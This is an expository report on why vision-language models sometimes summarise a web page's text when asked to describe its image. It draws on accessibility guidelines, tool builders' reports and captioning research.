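# Why vision-language models summarise surrounding text instead of describing the image

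## How a model receives a picture and the text around it

A vision-language model is a language model that takes both images and text as input and answers in text. Blind and low-vision people use these models to get descriptions of pictures on the web, most of which have no good description. The model can receive the picture alone or with the surrounding text, such as the article, product listing or HTML that contains it. Adding this text often makes the description more useful, but it can also lead the model to summarise the text instead of describing the picture.

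Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel (2024), in *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility*, encountered this problem while building a browser extension for blind users. They wanted GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model at the time, to describe a news photograph, and gave it the photograph along with the content of its web page. GPT-4V summarised the article instead, which this report calls the summarising failure. Such a summary may be accurate, but a blind reader learns nothing about the picture from it and could get the same information from the article.

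### From pixels to one sequence

A language model works on tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word, and it enters the model as a vector, a long list of numbers. A picture must also be converted into vectors before a language model can use it.

The conversion starts by cutting the image into small square patches, 16 by 16 pixels for instance. A vision encoder, which is a neural network of its own, turns the patches into vectors. It also lets the patches influence one another, so that each vector carries local detail and something of the whole scene, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains. These vectors do not yet fit the language model. A projector, usually a small network, maps them into the space in which the language model keeps its word vectors. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, used the simplest possible projector for their model LLaVA,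 a single matrix of learned numbers:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

Here $Z_v$ is the encoder's output, $W$ is the matrix, and $H_v$ is the resulting visual tokens. Newer models use more elaborate versions of the same idea. In Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba, the projector is a two-layer network that also compresses each block of 2 × 2 image vectors into one token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

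The number of tokens a picture takes up varies between models. Google's Gemma 3 cuts an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Anthropic counts one visual token for each block of 28 × 28 pixels, so the same image would take up 1,024 tokens in its Claude models. OpenAI's *image cost calculator* gives 1,229 input tokens for a slightly larger image of 1024 × 1024 pixels. The text of a web page often takes up more. The 24 pages on which Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel tested their extension averaged 1,620 words, many words take more than one token, and raw HTML adds markup. On such pages, the picture is the smaller part of the input, and much smaller with Gemma 3's 256 tokens.

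The visual tokens, the page text and the instruction now go into one sequence. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, write it as

$$z = [z^v; z^t; z^q]$$

with visual tokens first, then the tokens of the surrounding text, then those of the question. Other orders are possible. Qwen3-VL accepts pictures and text in any alternation, up to about 256,000 tokens, which is room enough for a very long web page.

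### How the model draws on the sequence

The model combines the tokens by attention: a set of weights that fix how much each position in the sequence draws on each other position. From every token's vector the model computes three further vectors, a query, a key and a value. The score between position $i$ and position $j$ is

$$a_{i,j} = \frac{\langle q_i, k_j \rangle}{\sqrt{d}} + M_{i,j}$$

where the first term measures how well the query at $i$ matches the key at $j$ (with $d$ the length of those vectors), and $M$ is a mask that rules out every position later than $i$. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and position $i$ receives the mix of values that those weights prescribe. A model runs many of these calculations side by side, in units called attention heads, and repeats the whole thing layer after layer.

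Because the weights add up to one, giving more weight to some tokens leaves less for the others. If all tokens scored equally, 256 visual tokens beside 1,620 text tokens would together get about 14% of the weight. Training makes the real scores far from equal, so this figure illustrates the trade-off but doesn't predict the actual share. Researchers have measured the actual weights inside models.

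The mask has a less obvious effect. When the picture comes first, its tokens cannot draw on the article at all, so their vectors come out the same with or without it. In that arrangement the article cannot distort the encoding of the picture. Whatever goes wrong does so at later positions, where the model puts the answer together. (Not every model works this way. T5Gemma 2, a relative of Gemma 3, has an encoder in which tokens draw on each other in both directions.)

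The answer comes out one token at a time:

$$p(y \mid x^v, x^t, q) = \prod_{n} p(y_n \mid x^v, x^t, q, y_{<n})$$

The model computes a probability for each possible next token given the picture $x^v$, the text $x^t$, the question $q$ and everything it has already written. An answer that opens like a news summary is therefore more likely to continue as one. Only the instruction can mark the picture as the thing to describe and the article as background, and it is just a few more tokens in the same sequence.

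Whether the instruction succeeds depends on training. Liu and colleagues started with a trained language model and a trained vision encoder, froze both, and trained only the matrix $W$ on 595,000 image–text pairs. Each example held a picture, a request to describe it briefly, and the original caption as the right answer. The input contained no article that the model could summarise instead. Qwen3-VL's developers began in a similar way but then trained the whole model on data that included web documents in which text and pictures alternate. In such documents, the text after a photograph usually continues the article. It seems plausible that this training makes the model more likely to continue or condense the article, though the report on Qwen3-VL contains no test of this.

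### Why anyone supplies the page text

A good description depends on where the picture appears, so leaving out the page text has a drawback, even though it may look like the safe choice. Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel give the example of a furnished room. A person describing it on a holiday-rental site would mention the number of seats, the amenities and the view, but in a sofa listing they would describe the sofa's style and details. The picture alone does not show which of these the reader wants.

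Guidelines for web authors make the same point. The *Images Tutorial* from W3C, the main standards body for the web, gives the example of a bird whose exact type and appearance may need only a brief mention on a website about parks, but a proper description on a website about birds. *Alternative Text*, a widely used guide from the accessibility organisation WebAIM, has a section headed "Context is Everything".

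There is some direct evidence that blind readers agree that context matters. Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, paired each of 18 images with three different Wikipedia articles. A picture of a church, for example, went with the articles on building materials, roofs and the Christian cross. Sighted volunteers described each picture in the context of each article, and 16 blind or low-vision participants rated 68 of the descriptions. A description's relevance to the article predicted its overall rating about as strongly as how well participants could imagine the picture (coefficients of 0.44 and 0.42), so imaginability alone did not account for the ratings. The study included only 16 blind or low-vision participants and one website, but the ratings of sighted participants showed the same pattern.

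Page text also supplies details that the picture cannot. A photograph of a car half under water may not show clearly whether it is a Ford Explorer or a Honda CR-V, but the text beside it often does. The text often identifies people too. One of the blind participants in Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel's study found the scene easier to imagine when the description used names instead of "a man" and "a woman".

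Models can also make too little use of the context. *MCM-DPO* (2025), a paper on generating descriptions for pictures on Twitter and Pinterest, lists models' insensitivity to contextual information among the reasons their output remains poor. So a developer who removes the page text to prevent summaries gets less relevant descriptions.

### Descriptions, captions and alt text

An image description replaces a picture for someone who cannot see it, while a caption accompanies a picture for readers who can, and often adds facts that the picture does not show. *Concadia* (Kreiss, Fang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates why the two are not interchangeable, using a photograph from Wikipedia's article on bananas. The description says that the photograph shows several bunches of bananas in a grocery store. The caption says that Cavendish bananas are the main variety in world trade.

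Alt text is a description of an image stored in a web page's code. Screen readers, which read pages aloud or render them in braille, present it in place of the image. Kreiss, Fang and colleagues estimated from a sample of 10,000 articles that about 91% of the images on English Wikipedia had a caption in 2020 but only 6% had alt text, some of which was just the words "alt text".

The rules for alt text come close to explicitly prohibiting summaries of the surrounding text. WHATWG, the group that maintains the HTML standard, requires that alt text never contain what could count as the picture's caption, and that it not repeat information from the prose next to the picture. It suggests imagining reading the page to someone over the phone without mentioning that there is a picture. Whatever you would say in place of the picture is a good start. WebAIM applies a similar rule to a portrait of Ellen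 Ochoa in a passage about her career. It recommends "Astronaut Ellen Ochoa" and rejects a version that calls her the first Hispanic woman to go into space, because the portrait does not show that and the passage already states it. On this view, writers should use the context to decide what to mention and which words to use, but should not report the context itself.

AI research has blurred the distinction between captions and descriptions by calling nearly all generation of text from pictures "image captioning". Some of that work is about captions, including *MUNIChus* (Chen, Plum and colleagues, 2026), a test built from BBC news photographs and their articles in nine languages. The model receives a photograph with its article and has to write the caption a newspaper would print. For one photograph, a model without the article produced "A crowd of people standing around each other", while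 the BBC's caption named two politicians and the ceremony in Belfast that they were attending. The test's prompt tells the model to include names, places and organisations and to connect the picture to the news, so taking facts from the article counts as a success. The same output could be a failure for a blind reader who asked what the photograph shows, so a high score on news captioning is not evidence that a model describes pictures well.

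### Three outcomes that look alike

Suppose an article reports that a river burst its banks overnight and that a driver escaped unhurt. Its photograph shows a red car half under water. The table shows three ways content from the article can end up in the model's answer, and a fourth error unrelated to the article. The outputs are made up for illustration.

| Outcome | Relation of text to picture | Example output |
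|---|---|---|
| Summarising failure: the text replaces the description | No disagreement needed | "A river burst its banks overnight. One driver escaped unhurt." |
| Leakage: facts found only in the text enter a real description | No disagreement needed | "A red car stands half under water after its driver escaped unhurt." |
| Text preference: the answer follows the text against the picture | The article wrongly calls the car white | Asked for the car's colour: "White." |
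| Invention: the model adds something that is in neither source | No misleading text present | "A dog is standing on the roof of the car." |

Leakage is the hardest of these to judge, because people want some of it. In Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel's sofa example, the description made from the picture alone called the fabric velvet-like, while the one informed by the listing correctly called it chenille, a detail a buyer would be glad to have. Their bad example is a photograph of the singer Billie Eilish holding several awards, posted with a text about a change of brand. The description that drew on the post included the claim that the gleam of the awards symbolised "a brand transformation". The useful test seems to be whether the picture offers any support for the borrowed detail, which it does for the fabric name but not for the symbolism.

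Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel found that the model made up details whether or not it had received any page text. The invented details included a factory near a car park, a small dog in a garden, and three doors on a cabinet that had four. An error in a description therefore does not by itself show that the surrounding text interfered. To show interference, an experimenter has to run the same picture and question without the text and compare the results.

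Tests of text preference also need a comparison with no added text. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) paired each of 499 pictures of scenes that defy common sense with a question and a false sentence supporting the commonsense answer. Without the false sentence, the six models they tested scored only between 8.6% and 56.3%. Many of the wrong answers that the false sentence seems to cause would have been wrong without it, because the model's general knowledge already favoured the same answer.

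Most experiments on competition between text and picture measure text preference. Lai and Huang likewise say that earlier studies typically ask which source a model follows when the two conflict. This is probably because such conflicts are easy to score. Pan and colleagues define a modality conflict as a case where the most likely answer given the picture alone differs from the most likely answer given the text alone. If the question is about the colour of a car, one answer counts for the picture and the other for the text. Open-ended descriptions are harder to score this way, since an article about a flood, for example, rarely says which objects are where in its photograph.

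The summarising failure is a different kind of error. A model that answers "white" has at least answered a question about the picture, whereas one that summarises the article has carried out a different task, and it can do so even when the article and photograph agree completely. In principle, a model could pass every conflict test and still summarise, or fail most of them and still describe the picture when asked. Conflict tests are relevant to the cause because they measure how strongly text can influence an answer, but very few experiments have directly checked whether that influence also leads models to summarise.

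## What builders of image-description tools reported

Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel first tried the simplest design for their browser extension, sending GPT-4V the image together with either the page's raw HTML or the text they had extracted from it. They write that the model "tended to repeat the webpage HTML or extracted text itself" instead of describing the image. Their only example is the summarised news article, and they cover the problem in about three sentences of a seventeen-page paper. They replaced the simple design with a pipeline that scores and filters the page text before the model receives it.

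In this remark about a design choice, Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel give no rate, no transcripts and no count of the pages they tried, and they don't print the prompt they used at that stage. They also don't separate the two inputs, raw HTML and clean text, so the summary of the news article may have followed either one. The remark combines two different mistakes, echoing a page's markup and condensing its article. Still, it deserves some weight, because what they saw led them to give up a simple design that would have saved them a lot of work.

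### An evaluation that found no such gap

Later in the same paper, Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel tested a design very close to the one they had abandoned. They took 24 images from 24 websites: six shops, six news sites, six social media pages and six blogs. GPT-4V described each image under three conditions and then shortened each description. This produced six descriptions per image, or 144 in all, containing 708 sentences.

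| What GPT-4V received | Mean length, long version | Mean length, short version |
|---|---|---|
| Image alone | 172 words | 56 words |
| Image and the page's HTML | 136 words | 49 words |
| Image and processed page text | 131 words | 57 words |

Two researchers scored the sentences without knowing which condition had produced them. They marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, objective or subjective, and relevant or irrelevant to the image in its context. Both first scored the same 99 sentences to check that they agreed, then divided up the rest. Their agreement on the shared sentences was moderate to substantial (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.53 to 0.79).

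All three conditions scored similarly on all three measures. These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier remark, because accuracy was scored strictly. Any text without matching visual evidence counted as an error, and one error made the whole sentence inaccurate. There is no visual evidence for a sentence about what happened before the photographer arrived, or what a minister said about it. If GPT-4V had often summarised the page when given the HTML, its accuracy should have been well below its accuracy with the image alone.

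Two other details point the same way. Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel list the kinds of error they found across all conditions, and none of them is a description that turned out to be a summary of the page. They also ran software that counts proper names, and the descriptions made from processed text contained more names than those made from HTML. A summary of a news story is usually full of names. (This second detail is weaker than it looks. GPT-4V often refused to name people in pictures, and the pipeline worked around the refusal by swapping names for letters and putting them back afterwards.)

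The study with blind participants can't settle this question because they rated only descriptions made from the image alone and descriptions made from processed text, not the HTML version.

### What may reconcile the two

Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel do not discuss the discrepancy, so every explanation of it is inference.

One possibility is that the failure was rare. If GPT-4V summarised one page in twenty, a set of 24 pages would contain no summary at all about 29% of the time:

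$$(1 - 0.05)^{24} \approx 0.29$$

At one page in ten, the chance falls to 8%, and at one in five it falls to about 0.5%. So rarity can explain the result only if "tended to" means "occasionally". Developers who try a handful of pages and see two bad outputs might well write "tended to", but that is a guess.

The small sample also limits what the scores could have shown. One complete summary among 24 long descriptions would lower the average accuracy for its condition by about 4% of its value, which is easy to miss with so few images. Six summaries, one for every news page, would lower it by a quarter, which is too much for the scores to be called similar. The scores are therefore consistent with an occasional failure, but not with one that affected a whole category of website. Scoring each sentence separately may also have missed some summarising, because a sentence such as "Flood water covers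 the town centre" could come from the article and still match the photograph.

The wording of the prompt seems to merit the most attention. The appendix gives the prompt for the HTML condition: "Describe the image for blind and low-vision users using the context." It opens with the instruction to describe the image, then specifies the readers, and gives the page a supporting role. In the second step, which produced the short versions, the model was told to make "the image description" more concise, again referring to the image. The early prompt may have been vaguer, in which case the same model could have summarised the text during development and still described the image in the evaluation.

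The input may also have changed. In the body of the paper, the HTML condition supplies the page's full HTML, but the appendix lists its input as "HTML of Webpage Text", which could mean only the elements that hold text, without scripts and menus. That would be easier for a model to handle than a raw page, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the early trouble also occurred with extracted text.

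Of these, a clearer prompt is probably the best single explanation, perhaps together with a failure rate that was modest to begin with. The evidence is thin because the early prompt is unknown. Other builders' experience helps a little, since they gave the same model or its successor different kinds of text and instructions.

### Text inside the picture and text beside it

In *Grounded Intuition of GPT-Vision's Abilities with Scientific Images* (2023), Hwang, Head and Callison-Burch examined GPT-4V soon after its release and concluded that it relied too heavily on text. Most of that text was inside the images, so the finding does little to confirm that models summarise surrounding text.

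They had the model describe 21 images from scientific papers, including photographs, graphs, tables, code and screenshots of whole pages. They prompted it twice for each image, once asking for alt text and once asking it to describe the image as if to someone who cannot see it. They then read the 42 outputs closely for patterns.

Hwang and colleagues' clearest case is a grid of twelve photographs of dishes, each with a printed label. With the true labels, GPT-4V's descriptions were nearly all excellent. The researchers then replaced the labels with false ones, which affected the descriptions of all twelve photographs under both prompts. When a steak with blue cheese butter was labelled "Chicken Noodle Soup", the model described a bowl of dark broth with a dollop of cream. The false label changed the description even though the model could recognise the steak. Without the labels, it described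 a seared steak with butter, and when asked to check the labels, it rejected the false one.

The screenshots come closest to the summarising failure. When GPT-4V received an image of a full page, it often began to summarise the paragraphs. On one page from a study of cooking with a voice assistant, it paraphrased a photograph's caption, a sentence from the methods section and a couple of sentences from the section before, but left out the research questions. It also turned the phrase "handle implicit conversation cues" into the meaningless "handling input conversion cycles". Summarising was reasonable here, since a person describing a page of prose to someone who can't see it would also report what it says, but the summary was inaccurate and incomplete. When asked for alt text for the same page, the model did nearly the opposite. It mentioned a figure and "two sections of text with bullet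 points" but reported almost nothing of their content.

Hwang and colleagues also gave the model each figure's caption and a paragraph that referred to the figure. This was similar to what the browser extension did, but on a smaller scale. In most cases, information from this text did not appear in the output. They list sixteen outputs that lacked the context and four that used it (two outputs are on both lists). Leaving out this information could make a description wrong. For a photograph of a kitchen, the caption identified the circled object as an Amazon Echo Dot, a small smart speaker. One description used this, while the other called the object a clock on the wall.

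The same model that supposedly relied too much on text thus mostly ignored the text beside the picture. Neither of the two prompts mentioned the context or warned the model against copying it, so a vague prompt is evidently not enough to produce summaries when the surrounding text is a caption and one paragraph. A whole web page may be different, either because it is much longer or because an article is a complete text and so more natural to summarise. Hwang and colleagues caution against inferring frequencies or causes from their examples.

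### Page text that did not displace the picture

A much larger trial of GPT-4V with web pages went well. *VisCon-100K* (Kumar, Chaabane and Wu, 2025) used GPT-4V to write training data for other vision-language models. The model produced about 100,000 "contextual captions" from 45,000 web documents. These are long image descriptions enriched with facts from the page. The model received the image, the page's address, any alt text and the page's text, with a marker showing where the image had stood and other markers for the remaining pictures.

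Their prompt is far more explicit than the one in the browser extension's evaluation. It begins with "Describe the image in detail" and only then introduces the page, as a way to enrich the description. It directs the model to the text around the image's marker and instructs it to "strictly ignore any information that is not present in the input image" and never to mention the page as a source.

This worked only partly in one published example. The page is a news story about tourists returning to Sousse in Tunisia, three years after a gunman killed 38 people there. The photograph shows people exercising on the beach in front of a hotel. GPT-4V described the women with their arms stretched out, the water they kicked up, the straw umbrellas and the white hotel, and it took the name of the place from the page. It also discussed the return of visitors, the "tragic events of 2015" and how well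 the mood of the photo matched the article's "broader narrative", although the prompt had ruled out nearly all of that. The output still described the picture, despite heavy leakage from the article.

The page text also seems to have led GPT-4V to leave out some visual detail. A second description, which it wrote without the page, includes palm trees, a clear sky, swimwear and seven people in the foreground. The contextual description includes none of these and focuses on the history of the resort. It does identify the activity as an aqua aerobics class, whereas the other suggests a dance or a jump for the camera. This is only one pair of descriptions, so it doesn't support a general claim.

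Across the whole collection, Kumar and colleagues measured the proportion of each caption's words that also occur on the page, leaving out common words such as "the" and treating different forms of a word as the same. The average was 0.24. Captions copied from the page would score close to 1, so most captions cannot have been copied wholesale. But a minority could have been, because if 5% were pure copies and the other 95% averaged 0.20, the overall average would still be 0.24. Summaries that reworded the page would be even harder to detect with this measure.

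Kumar and colleagues also further trained an open model, IDEFICS2, on conversations built from these captions. It averaged 68.2 across six tests of image understanding, compared with 65.5 with captions written without the page and 63.3 with neither. The higher score is indirect evidence that not many of the captions described articles instead of pictures, but it doesn't rule out a few thousand bad ones among 100,000.

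This set-up differed from the browser extension's first design in at least three ways. The text was clean, the pages were shorter (most had between 500 and 1,000 tokens), and the prompt was strict. Any of these could explain the better outcome.

*BLUEX Revisited* (2025) gives a cleaner comparison, though with a different sort of text, exam questions. Researchers in Brazil wanted to test language models that cannot take images on entrance exams for two leading universities, in which many questions include a picture. They had GPT-4o, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4V, describe every picture twice, once from the picture alone and once with the question and answer options included. The descriptions were on average half as long when the model also saw the question and options.

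GPT-4o's shorter descriptions evidently kept most of what mattered in the picture and did not just restate the question. The models that answered the exam were always given the question, so a restatement would have added nothing new. Yet all 18 models scored higher on the picture questions with the short descriptions than with no description. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, rose from 66.8% to 73.9%. The long descriptions brought it to 74.1%, and no model's scores with the two kinds of description differed by more than three percentage points.

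The exam result doesn't justify expecting the same from a news article. An exam question refers to its picture and makes clear which part is important, while an article usually does neither and can be read in full without its photograph. The exam result does show that surrounding text can make a description more focused without replacing it, at least when the text directs the model to the picture.

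### The opposite complaint

Some builders have had trouble getting models to use the surrounding text at all. Before settling on GPT-4V, Kumar and colleagues tried two open models, ShareGPT4V and LLaVA-1.5. In a check of 100 samples, the models often left out information from the page and sometimes invented details. They suggest this was because the models had not been trained on images with web context.

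*MCM-DPO*, the paper on Twitter and Pinterest images, lists insensitivity to context among models' weaknesses, but its evidence for this is less direct. The researchers gave nine open models images and their posts, with two examples of short alt text to imitate, and compared the results with alt text that users had written. Scores were low, and no model got above 21 out of 100 on Pinterest images on a measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share. The researchers concluded that such models are poorly suited to a task that depends on context.

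However, a model's description can have low overlap with the reference for several reasons. A model will score badly if it ignores the post, or if it describes everything in the picture at length, since users keep alt text short. A model that copies the post will usually score badly too. The researchers warn that a good description should not simply repeat the context, but they didn't test the models without the post, so their scores can't show which of these faults a model had.

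The complaints that models ignore context and that they summarise it are compatible. Most of the models that builders accuse of ignoring context are small open ones trained mainly on captioned images, while the one that summarised, GPT-4V, was the leading commercial model of its time. GPT-4V also showed both patterns, ignoring captions in Hwang and colleagues' trial and reproducing whole pages in the browser extension. Models therefore don't seem to have one fixed tendency to use surrounding text, since their behaviour varied between these trials along with the amount of text, its form and the instruction.

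### Newer models and the limits of builders' reports

GPT-4V dates from 2023, and there seems to be no published test of the summarising failure on any model released in 2026. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes closest. The researchers show a model an image with a caption that describes a different scene, and tell it to report one of the two. A second model then judges whether the answer is closer to the image, the caption or neither. This detects when a model reports the text after being asked about the picture, which is very close to the summarising failure. But the text is a caption rather than an article, and it contradicts the image, so the experiment does not cover the ordinary case in which a page and its photograph agree.

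Other work from 2026 is less directly relevant. Lai and Huang ask models questions about a picture, and one of their prompts tells the model to answer "directly and concisely", which leaves little room for a summary. *Read, Parse, Describe* (2026) treats alt text as one field in a full transcription of a document, so the description has to fit the right object, caption and place on the page. This approach is sensible, but testing whether alt text fits the page does not show whether the model summarised the page's text instead of describing the image. It is still unclear whether current models summarise when they receive a picture with a long article.

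One clear case is enough to show that a failure can happen, and Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel describe one. Builders' reports are poor evidence of how often it happens, because builders write about the obstacles that shaped their design and seldom about the ones they never met. Kumar and colleagues, for example, do not mention summaries, which may mean that there were none or that nobody looked for them among 100,000 captions. It is also impossible to identify a cause from these reports, since no two of them involved the same text, prompt and task.

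A direct test would not be difficult. A tester would take pages whose text agrees with the picture and run each picture with and without the text, under both a vague and an explicit prompt. Coders would then judge whether each output describes the picture at all, which the 2024 evaluation did not ask them to do. The test would also need more pages, because if one page in twenty triggers a summary, a tester has to try 59 pages for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

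## How much human-written captions take from the text

One possible cause of the summarising failure is the data that models learn from. Much of the text that people print with pictures is captions, and captions often repeat what the document already says. A model trained on such documents might learn that a picture calls for more of the document's content. The argument has four premises:

1. In the data that vision-language models learn from, the text that goes with a picture is mostly a caption and not a description.
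2. Captions take much of their content from the document around them.
3. A model that sees documents, pictures and captions together in training learns to respond to a picture with content from the document.
4. This habit survives later instruction training, in which a model learns to carry out users' requests, so it also appears when someone asks for a description.

The second premise has the most evidence, from scientific papers and news. The third has some, from small models trained only to write captions. The first holds for Wikipedia, where captions far outnumber alt texts, but it is doubtful for training data in general. Nobody seems to have tested the fourth. (A separate explanation, for which there is a theorem, starts from the unequal amounts of text and image data and not from what captions contain.)

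### Scientific figures

Researchers have measured the overlap between captions and documents most closely in scientific papers. Hsu, Giles and Huang (2021) began this work in *SCICAP*. They collected 133,543 single-panel graphs from computer science papers and trained a small network to write their captions, comparing versions that received the image, some text, or both. On BLEU-4, which counts runs of up to four words shared with the author's caption, the image-only version scored 0.0219 and the text-only version 0.0213. The text was only the titles, legends and axis labels inside the graph, so this comparison does not test how much captions take from the surrounding paper. Both scores are also so close to zero that neither version had learned to write usable captions.

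In *Summaries as Captions*, Huang, Hsu and colleagues (2023) took graphs from papers and extracted the paragraph that mentions each one ("Figure 3 shows ..."). They then used software to match the words of each caption with words of similar meaning in its paragraph, leaving out common words such as "the".

| Source text | Share of caption words with a match |
|---|---|
| Text read off the figure | 34.75% |
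| Random paragraph from the same paper | 44.43% |
| Sentence that mentions the figure | 53.43% |
| Paragraph that mentions the figure | 75.19% |
| That paragraph plus text read off the figure | 76.68% |

The 76.68% overstates how much captions take from the document. A random paragraph already covers 44% of a caption's words, because a paper uses the same vocabulary throughout, though the paragraph that mentions the figure covers far more (75.19%). The text inside the figure covers about 35% on its own but adds only 1.5 points to that paragraph's coverage. Roughly a third of the caption's words therefore occur in both places (75.19 + 34.75 − 76.68 ≈ 33), and the author could have taken them from either. Only about 13% of the paragraph's words appear in the caption, as one would expect of a summary.

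Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned PEGASUS, a summarising model, to turn these paragraphs into captions without seeing the image. They compared it with two systems that worked from the image alone: TrOCR, which reads printed and handwritten text, and a combination of the image encoder BEiT and the language model GPT-2. On ROUGE-2, which measures shared pairs of neighbouring words, PEGASUS scored 0.205 with the paragraph alone and 0.212 with the figure's text added. TrOCR scored 0.073 and the BEiT combination 0.042. Copying the sentence that mentions the figure scored 0.139, nearly twice as much as the better vision system.

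In a first round of human ratings, 20 online workers per figure picked the worst of four captions for 90 figures. The caption from TrOCR, a vision system, came last, alone or tied, for 41 figures, and the author's own did for 19. Three PhD students then ranked the authors' captions against those of two PEGASUS versions. The version trained only on longer captions had an average rank of 1.93, about the same as the authors' 1.92 (lower is better), while the version trained on all captions did worse, at 2.15. The students agreed only weakly, and they saw no captions from a vision system because the researchers had dropped TrOCR after the first round.

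These results show that summarising text is a good way to imitate published captions, which are often poor. Members of the team rated 399 of them and found that only 16% described anything visual, such as a colour, shape or trend, and that 54% were unhelpful. Captions that described the figure tended to be rated more helpful (a correlation of 0.52). Huang and colleagues warn that their method neglects visual content, which could make captions less useful for accessibility.

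Other small models also relied on the text. Huang and colleagues point out that the best model in *SciCap+* (2023), which supplied paragraphs, figures and the text inside the figures, did not use the figure's imagery beyond that text. In *Figuring out Figures*, Cao and Liu (2024) got a BLEU score of 6.71 out of 100 from text alone, 4.92 from text and image, and 1.02 from the image alone. Adding the image seemed to lower the score, but the comparison was uneven because the combined model used a smaller language model to write its captions. Some of the text also nearly repeated the caption. Cao and Liu suggest that graphs were so hard for the image encoder to parse that ignoring them was the easiest thing for the model to learn. This is close to the third premise.

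More capable models wrote better captions when they had the image as well as the text. In *Do Large Multimodal Models Solve Caption Generation for Scientific Figures?*, Hsu, Hsu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4V write two captions for each of 200 figures, one from the paragraphs alone and one from the paragraphs and the image. Three professional editors ranked the caption that used the image higher in 82.5%, 66% and 56% of cases, so the third editor was nearly indifferent.

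Hsu and colleagues also found that readers do not always prefer the caption closer to the author's. On graphs, PEGASUS matched the authors' wording much more closely than GPT-4V given both inputs (ROUGE-2 of 0.234 versus 0.135). Yet the editors preferred GPT-4V's captions to every other system's and to the authors' own.

Work since then has treated text and image as complementary. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Caption Generation in Scientific Documents* (2025) combines several language models that draw on both, and its captions are more informative than the authors' own. *LaMP-Cap* (2025) adds more text, the captions of up to three other figures from the same paper, which brings the output closer to the author's caption. In the retrospective *Five Years of SciCap* (2025), Huang, Rossi and colleagues still conclude that captioning a figure is more like summarising its context than describing it,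 but they concede that many captioning projects, including their own, did not fully check captions against the figures.

### News photographs

Graphs differ from most pictures on the web because authors usually discuss them in the text. News photographs are a better comparison, and the builders' one concrete example of the summarising failure involved a news article. *BreakingNews* (2016) attributed poor results to the low correlation between news captions and what the photographs show. Yang and Okazaki (2020), in *Image Caption Generation for News Articles*, found that the article provides the primary information for reproducing journalists' captions, while the image improves the quality of the generated captions.

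Two later studies measured this by removing one of the inputs. In *Visually-Aware Context Modeling for News Image Captioning*, Qu, Tuytelaars and Moens (2023) trained the language model BART with and without the photographs. In *Let's not Quote out of Context*, Kalarani, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2023) ran their own model with and without the article. The scores use CIDEr, which measures overlap with the journalist's caption and gives extra weight to rare words such as names. GoodNews and NYTimes800k are large collections of news photographs with their articles.

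| Study and collection | Article only | Image only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, GoodNews | 55.24 | – | 58.55 |
| Qu and colleagues, NYTimes800k | 51.76 | – | 54.45 |
| Kalarani and colleagues, GoodNews | – | 18.04 | 72.33 |

The models differ between rows, so only numbers within a row are comparable. Removing the photograph lowered the score by about three points, while removing the article lowered it by 54. But the article-only model wrote the same caption for every photograph in an article, and the average score can stay high despite this serious fault. CIDEr also exaggerates the article's importance because it gives the most credit for names, which a photograph rarely shows.

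In an appendix, Qu and colleagues tested plain summarising by giving BART only the opening sentences of the GoodNews article and the sentences that another model had judged closest to the photograph. BART itself received no image, yet it scored 59.21, slightly more than with the full article and the image. Selecting the names that match faces in the photograph also improved captions. They then added a training step that makes the model draw more on the article by pulling its internal representations towards those of a text-only copy. This raised the score of their nearly complete system on GoodNews from 64.07 to 65.42, so training a model to rely more on the text improves its score on these collections.

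The image matters more for checking whether a caption is true than for imitating a journalist's wording, where the article is far more useful. Kalarani and colleagues took real news captions and changed a word or phrase in some of them, for example turning a peaceful march into a violent one. They then tested whether their model could tell which captions fitted the photograph and article. It was right 67.0% of the time without the article, 65.2% without the image and 73.0% with both, so the image and article were about equally useful for this task.

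### Captions and descriptions of the same picture

The Wikipedia collection Concadia allows a more direct comparison, because each of its 96,918 images has both a caption and a description. Names make up more than 26% of the words in the captions and more than 15% of those in the descriptions. Kreiss and colleagues trained the same models to write either captions or descriptions, with and without the paragraph that follows the image. For one model, adding the paragraph raised the CIDEr score for captions from 0.10 to 0.15, but the score for descriptions only from 0.21 to 0.23. (The news studies report CIDEr scores multiplied by 100.) An unrelated paragraph did not produce this gain. Captions therefore depend more on the document than descriptions do, even for the same image.

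Kreiss and colleagues also had 277 people rate texts by their weakest model and by humans. The raters found the model's descriptions more useful than its captions for imagining the picture, but learned more from its captions about what the picture did not show. The human texts differed in the same way. This supports a modest form of the third premise, that a model picks up the purpose of the texts it learns to write.

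The same paper gives reasons to doubt the first premise. Many well-known training collections consist of descriptions. People wrote the texts in MS-COCO after seeing only the picture. The texts in Conceptual Captions, despite its name, are alt text taken from the web. Neither collection includes the surrounding page, so a model cannot learn from them to copy its text. The hypothesis therefore depends on training data that keeps pictures and page text together, such as the web documents used for Qwen3-VL.

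### Weak points in the argument

Some of the summarising may come from loosely worded prompts. Given a photograph, an article and such a prompt, the model condenses the article as if asked for a newspaper caption. Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel's early prompt is unknown, so this could have happened with GPT-4V. If it did, the failure should mostly disappear when the prompt explains that the reader cannot see the picture and wants to know what it shows. If the cause is instead a habit of summarising that persists after instruction training, that prompt should still produce at least some summaries.

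GPT-4V's reported output also doesn't look much like a caption. The model summarised the article or repeated the page's text or HTML, whereas captions in the two news collections average 18 words and usually relate to the particular photograph. Captions do not contain HTML, so learning from them cannot explain the repeated HTML. A general tendency to copy or continue documents would explain it better, and might explain the summaries too.

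Overlap between captions and documents also cannot show what a given model learned from them. OpenAI has not published GPT-4V's training data, so outsiders cannot check how many captions it contained or whether it included the pages alongside them.
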